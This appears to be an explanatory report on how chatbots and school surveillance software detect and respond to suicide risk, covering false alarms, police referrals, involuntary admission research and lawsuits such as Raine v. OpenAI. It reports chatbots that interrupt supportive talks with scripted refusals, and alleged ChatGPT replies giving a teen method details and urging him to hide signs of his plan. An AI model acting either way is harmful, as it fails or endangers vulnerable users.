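People without recent suicidal thoughts ranked crisis resources and human handovers 1.30 places higher, on average, than replies that continued the conversation. The gap was 0.54 places among people with recent suicidal thoughts, and only 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. Nepal and colleagues describe a similar pattern called *help negation*, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help.

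The people least likely to need crisis resources were the most in favour of them, which is mildly reassuring about false alarms. But they were imagining a reply to someone who had openly mentioned suicide, and they might feel differently about receiving a helpline number after complaining about their manager.

There is little sign that referrals lead people to professional help. In the survey, people whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support were about as likely as others to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00).

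None of the 53 people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* reported calling a helpline after using a chatbot in a crisis, even when it had repeatedly recommended one. One person wrote that they became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep. However, 79% were satisfied with their conversation, and 60% afterwards used a coping exercise, sought professional care or talked to someone they knew. All of these people were in crisis, so their complaints about referrals are about how the chatbot responded, not about being wrongly flagged.

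Users' complaints about being suddenly switched to a different model are anecdotal. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that can pass a message to a different model when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and that users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users later filled an OpenAI question-and-answer session on Reddit with criticism. According to The Decoder, they reported that venting about work and emotional statements without suicidal intent had triggered the system. One user accused the company of "outright denying service to paying customers who are safe".

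The people who join such a session are unusually engaged, so their complaints don't show how common the problem is. Some of the switches may also not have been errors, because a system designed to reroute emotional messages can reroute one about a bad day at work without classifying it as a suicide risk.

Users also complained that the newer models were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that the models' empathy scores had not changed. The abruptness of a switch may matter more than the tone of any one reply. The same paper describes how users of the companion app Replika reported feelings of loss and betrayal after an update suddenly changed its behaviour.

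A chatbot can also refuse to continue. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm caused when a chatbot interrupts a supportive conversation with a scripted disclaimer. Users quoted in the paper called these replies "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and some felt they had to fight the chatbot for empathy. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

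None of these sources followed people to find out whether they disclosed less after a false alarm. An experiment could test this by giving people who are venting either an ordinary supportive reply or a scripted referral, then comparing what they say next and whether they come back.

### Alerts to schools, relatives and friends

An alert shows someone else what a person wrote, and American schools have the longest experience with this. Many, short of money and staff, have bought software that scans pupils' writing on school devices and accounts, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times estimate that schools monitor almost half of American schoolchildren for signs of self-harm or suicide risk.

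Vendors rarely publish their false-alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reports that a program called Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds as non-issues, including over 200 alerts about homework. One former student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The alerts also covered violence and nudity, so the false-alarm rate for suicide risk alone could be higher or lower.

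In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, or about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* quotes a pupil whom the principal called in over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad that the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much". A counsellor in the same district valued the alerts because they helped her meet and build relationships with students she didn't know.

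The Associated Press article *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* describes a school board that stopped using surveillance software after a student raised concerns about losing trust in teachers. The board decided the software was not worth the risk to pupils' relationships with adults.

Students in Lawrence sued the school district over what their complaint calls "drag-net searches and seizures", the Lawrence Journal-World reported. The district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. But Smith found that the district had switched to a similar product (*School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*).

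The software also finds pupils who need help. Lawrence officials say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and K-12 Dive reports that school staff and health care providers described successes to RAND's researchers. These accounts come from people who use the software, and they have no comparison group. An essay in Time points out that nobody had documented how many at-risk students the programs missed, or whether flagged students later received care or had violent encounters with the police.

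In October 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans tried alerting friends through a free app, Samaritans Radar. Anyone could sign up and receive an email when someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase such as "hate myself". The app did not tell the person who had written the tweet or ask for their consent. Critics objected to the loss of privacy and warned that bullies could use the alerts to learn when a target was vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently. More accurate detection would not have resolved these objections, because a correct alert would have been even more useful to a bully.

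ChatGPT's Trusted Contact avoids part of this problem because the user chooses who may be told. Teenagers have less choice with OpenAI's alerts to parents. Even a correct alert can do harm if it reaches the wrong relative. One adult in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had turned to a chatbot after a fight with their family. They lived in a homophobic area and had not told their family or friends that they were LGBTQ.

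### Police visits

The evidence on police visits prompted by software consists mostly of individual accounts and a few local counts. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes a mother in Neosho, Missouri, who woke before dawn to a police flashlight at the window. An officer had come to check on her 16-year-old daughter, whose school laptop was monitored by software the mother knew nothing about. A visit like this can be terrifying whether or not the alert is right, though it can save a life if it is.

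In Polk County, Florida, a school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 cases under the Baker Act, a state law that allows authorities to hold people against their will for a mental health examination. That is about one case for every seven alerts. Lurye doesn't report how many of these children were at risk, so it is unclear how many of the 72 cases were false alarms. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told her that many children remember such examinations as "a really traumatic and damaging experience".

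When schools monitor for violence, a joke can lead to arrest. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing people, and Gaggle flagged it. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Police arrested her and, according to her mother, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

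The possibility of a police visit can also affect people no system has flagged. Speaking of Suicide (2025) lists it among the reasons people hide suicidal thoughts, because many fear that whoever they tell will call the police and have them taken to a psychiatric hospital. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that being hospitalized would leave nobody to care for their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. If chatbots became known for calling the police, people with the same fear might stop confiding in them too.

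### Involuntary admission

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on forced treatment. It covers 16,630 adults under 65 who had their first evaluation for involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2014 and 2023. About half had reportedly attempted suicide, and others were thought to be a danger to someone else or unable to care for themselves. Doctors admitted 78% of the patients and released the rest, usually with a referral to voluntary outpatient care.

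A direct comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because doctors try to admit the patients at greatest risk. The researchers therefore used a *quasi-experiment*, a situation in which something close to chance decides who gets a treatment. Emergency doctors took the next urgent case on the list, so chance largely decided whether a patient saw a strict doctor or a lenient one. Doctors near the lenient end admitted 64% of their patients, while those near the strict end admitted 93%. The researchers compared patients at the same hospital and on similar shifts:

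effect of admission = difference in outcomes / difference in admission rates

For example, suppose strict doctors admit 29 more of every 100 patients than lenient doctors do, and 0.29 more of every 100 of their patients die. If admission is the only reason for the difference in deaths, the extra deaths must come from those 29 patients. The effect is then 0.29 extra deaths per 29 admissions, or one per 100.

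The study found something close to this for patients whom some of the doctors would have admitted and others would have released. The table shows these patients' estimated outcomes within three months.

| Outcome | If released | If admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Admission may do harm by disrupting people's lives. It reduced earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, or about 19% of what employed patients had been earning. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, it raised shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that admission led people to use less outpatient care afterwards, and little evidence that patients overdosed because they had lost their tolerance to drugs. Their test was too imprecise to show whether the evaluation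 itself did harm.

The estimate covers only the judgement calls, the roughly 43% of people evaluated whom some doctors would admit and others would release. The researchers stress in Liberty Street Economics (2025), a New York Federal Reserve blog, that it doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit. It also excludes patients whom every doctor would release, probably including someone taken to hospital over an obvious joke. Allegheny County admits an unusually high share of patients, so borderline patients elsewhere may be more seriously ill and might benefit from admission.

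deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the admitted patients may have been more ill. This would be a serious flaw in a direct comparison, but the study compares the patients of strict and lenient doctors. Traits such as age, sex and education helped predict who was admitted but not which kind of doctor a patient saw. deBoer also describes the judgement calls as patients about whom two doctors disagreed. In fact, one doctor decided each case, and the researchers inferred the size of the group from differences between doctors.

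A related weakness that is harder to dismiss is that the researchers excluded people who entered hospital voluntarily, including some whom a doctor had just decided not to hold. If these people were sicker than the others doctors released, leaving them out would make release look safer than it was.

The study weakens the argument that an unnecessary admission does no harm beyond a few unpleasant days and is always the safer choice. It doesn't show what happens to people whom software flags by mistake, because relatives and friends had referred nearly half of the patients, and police or medical staff had referred most of the others.

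### Wrong readings and heavy responses

Some harms come from the misreading itself. A person who jokes about homework feels misunderstood when a chatbot replies with a helpline number, and a pupil has to explain a flagged short story to the principal. Better detection would prevent these harms, as would asking what the person meant before doing anything else. Gould's trial suggests that asking directly is safe.

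Other harms come from a heavy response and would remain even if every flag were correct. A repeated script can also make a suicidal person feel dismissed, an alert can expose them to a hostile relative, and an admission can cause them to lose pay. In Allegheny County, doctors examined each patient in person, and admission still appeared to harm borderline patients on average. Reducing these harms requires a different response, such as contacting someone the person has chosen or offering help they can refuse.

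Fear of a drastic response also makes detection harder. Someone who expects the police to be called may hide suicidal thoughts or pass them off as a joke, and a system that analyzes only their words is then less likely to detect the risk.

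## What missed signals do, and what case records can show

When a chatbot misses a sign of suicide risk, it may give an ordinary reply and offer no help. It may also agree with the user that life is hopeless, or answer a dangerous question that it would have refused if it had considered the user's earlier distress. The most detailed accounts of such failures come from lawsuits, some of which concern deaths. Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

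### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes the conversations at length. Its claims are allegations, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death.

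According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing that he felt lonely and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings, but did not suggest talking to a professional. At that point the messages may have been venting, and a careful reader might have taken them that way.

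In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. The family's lawyers argue that this "should have triggered every safety protocol". One ambiguous message is weak support for that claim, but it was a good reason to ask him directly about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT instead told him that many anxious people take comfort in imagining a way out.

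The complaint alleges that over the following months ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources. It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting help, and that when Adam wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plan and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep that sign hidden. In their last conversation, it allegedly treated his wish to die as understandable and did not challenge it.

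### Flags that led to nothing

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software detected the danger, although these replies don't seem to reflect it. According to the family's lawyers, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT regularly refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

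If this is right, the main failure was in the response, not in detection. Any one of those flags could have been a mistake, but twenty in a week are much harder to dismiss, especially when ChatGPT's memory had recorded that the user was 16. In Fortune's (2025) summary of the allegation, OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but had not ended them.

The complaint also describes one clear miss. The last image Adam uploaded, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier conversations about suicide. The lawyers contrast this with OpenAI's documentation, which they say reports accuracy of up to 99.8% in detecting self-harm content. Both claims could be true, because a system can classify nearly every test item correctly and still misjudge an image whose meaning depends on earlier conversations.

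It is not clear when the system produced these scores. The family's lawyers may have run the conversations through OpenAI's moderation service themselves, because OpenAI offers it to outside developers and the family sued before they could have obtained the company's internal records through the court. In that case, the scores would show that OpenAI's software could detect the danger, but not that anything at the company had flagged Adam while he was alive.

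According to the complaint, OpenAI's published rules for its models were also to blame. The rules allegedly required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. A chatbot following that last rule could not ask the question most likely to reveal whether someone was joking, curious or in danger.

The lawyers argue that a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. Ending the discussion is the most doubtful of these steps, because it could have left a suicidal teenager alone in the middle of the night. ChatGPT could have refused to discuss methods but kept talking to him about his safety, while OpenAI alerted his parents. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents that autumn.

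### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT". It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had got past some of ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions.

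ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, which it could hardly have done without detecting some risk. This supports the view that detection mostly worked. The two sides disagree about whether those referrals were an adequate response when, as the family alleges, other replies gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from telling his family.

The two sides agree on more of Adam's history than their dispute suggests. The complaint itself quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT caused his suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT made him more likely to act on them.

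On the day the family sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which admits to two weaknesses without discussing any particular case. The first is that safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. The second weakness is the only one that is a failure of detection. OpenAI's classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, so the software fails to block content that it should.

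In February 2026, a judge in San Francisco combined *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned that judge. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible.

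### Other failures in later cases

Many more lawsuits have followed. Fortune reported seven in a single day in November 2025, four of them about people who had died by suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and several more private plaintiffs sued within two days in October 2026. A few of the later cases allege different failures from those in *Raine*.

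One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. If those sessions were typical, much of the conversation may have looked like ordinary study of philosophy. A classifier trained to find statements about wanting to die could easily miss hopelessness expressed this way, and one that flagged it would probably also flag many philosophy students.

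In another case, the alleged warnings went to the company itself. Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026 over psychological harm, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, according to Tech Observer. Fixing that problem would require enough staff to read and answer such messages, rather than a better classifier.

A third group of cases concerns danger to other people. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of the victims sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter to the authorities. They claim that OpenAI had already flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). As in *Raine*, the plaintiffs allege that the company had a warning and did too little in response.

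### What the cases cannot show

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots miss suicide risk, because a conversation usually enters the record only after serious harm. Nobody has counted the similar conversations after which the user called a friend, went to sleep or felt better. The record also leaves out deaths in which a chatbot may have played a part but nobody checked. The Raine family's lawyers say that ChatGPT's role in Adam Raine's death would have stayed hidden if his parents had not searched his devices.

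Some ChatGPT users will die by suicide whether or not the chatbot affects their risk. Lawyers for several of the families filed a petition with the Superior Court of California that cites 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000, about 9,600 of them would die by suicide in a year if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 96 more or fewer deaths. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect.

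The published excerpts may also be misleading, because either side could quote accurately and still give a false impression of thousands of messages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the Raines quoted only selected parts of the conversations, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the missing parts support the family's account or the company's.

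Even the full transcripts would not settle what caused Adam's death, because they can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently. He might have found the same information elsewhere, or one good reply might have led him to tell his mother. The transcripts also leave out much of what was happening at home and at school. And an ambiguous message from December looks much more alarming to someone who knows he died in April.

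A court can still reach a decision. Under California law, a company can be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in causing harm, even if there were other causes. A jury applying this test to one death would not be estimating how chatbots affect suicide in general.

Surveys of chatbot users can't provide that estimate either, because they miss people who have died. Also, people who feel worse may turn to chatbots more often, so a link between heavy use and suicidal thoughts could arise even if the chatbots did no harm.

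A stronger test would stagger the release of a new safeguard, as companies do with new features. OpenAI could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months early and compare what happened to the two groups. But suicide is so rare that the study would need about 11 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in deaths over a year. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI would have to match their accounts to death records, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. A study of suicide attempts could be smaller because attempts are more common, but many are never officially recorded.

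### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". But human reviewers could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced an exception for minors. Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

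OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change for adults. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, it describes offering crisis resources, encouraging users to contact professionals or loved ones, and alerting parents. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help. The post neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 statement about the police.

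AI companies have good reason to treat threats of violence against others differently from suicide risk. A potential victim of violence usually doesn't know about the threat and can't act on it, while a suicidal user is in the conversation and may accept help. The number of people involved also matters. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If it asked the police to check on just 1 in 100 of them, they would make 12,000 visits a week. Many would be unnecessary, and fear of them could lead other users to hide their thoughts.

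The strongest objection to a policy of never calling emergency services for adults is that a user may be alone, have named no trusted contact and have said that they are about to act. A police visit or an ambulance might then be the only help that could arrive in time. The policy allows some of these deaths in order to protect privacy and keep everyone else's trust. Nobody has published the data needed to judge whether it saves lives overall.

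### What the law requires

In 2025, New York and California passed laws that require companies to respond to suicidal users of *companion chatbots* (roughly, chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user). New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Whether the laws cover a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on how courts read the definitions. The table gives the main duties in the laws as passed.

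| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Expressions of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, with "evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation | Expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, using "reasonable efforts" |
| Do | Refer the user to crisis services, have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and publish details of the protocol | Refer the user to crisis services |
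| Report | From July 2027, the number of crisis referrals each year and the protocols in use | No annual report |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general |
| Minimum accuracy | None | None |

Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a limit on false alarms. California's annual count of referrals won't show how sensitive a system is or how often it raises false alarms, because the count will combine banners shown to suicidal users with banners shown to people joking about homework, and it will leave out everyone the system missed.

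*Raine* shows that a duty to refer users to help may achieve little by itself. If ChatGPT did direct Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it did much of what both laws now require when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California also requires a protocol against harmful content, which is closer to what his parents say went wrong because it covers what else the chatbot tells a suicidal user.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 rely mainly on a different argument, that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, particularly to parents. A company that advertised a misleading accuracy figure for its suicide-risk detection could face the same accusation, even though neither the California nor the New York law requires it to publish an accuracy figure.
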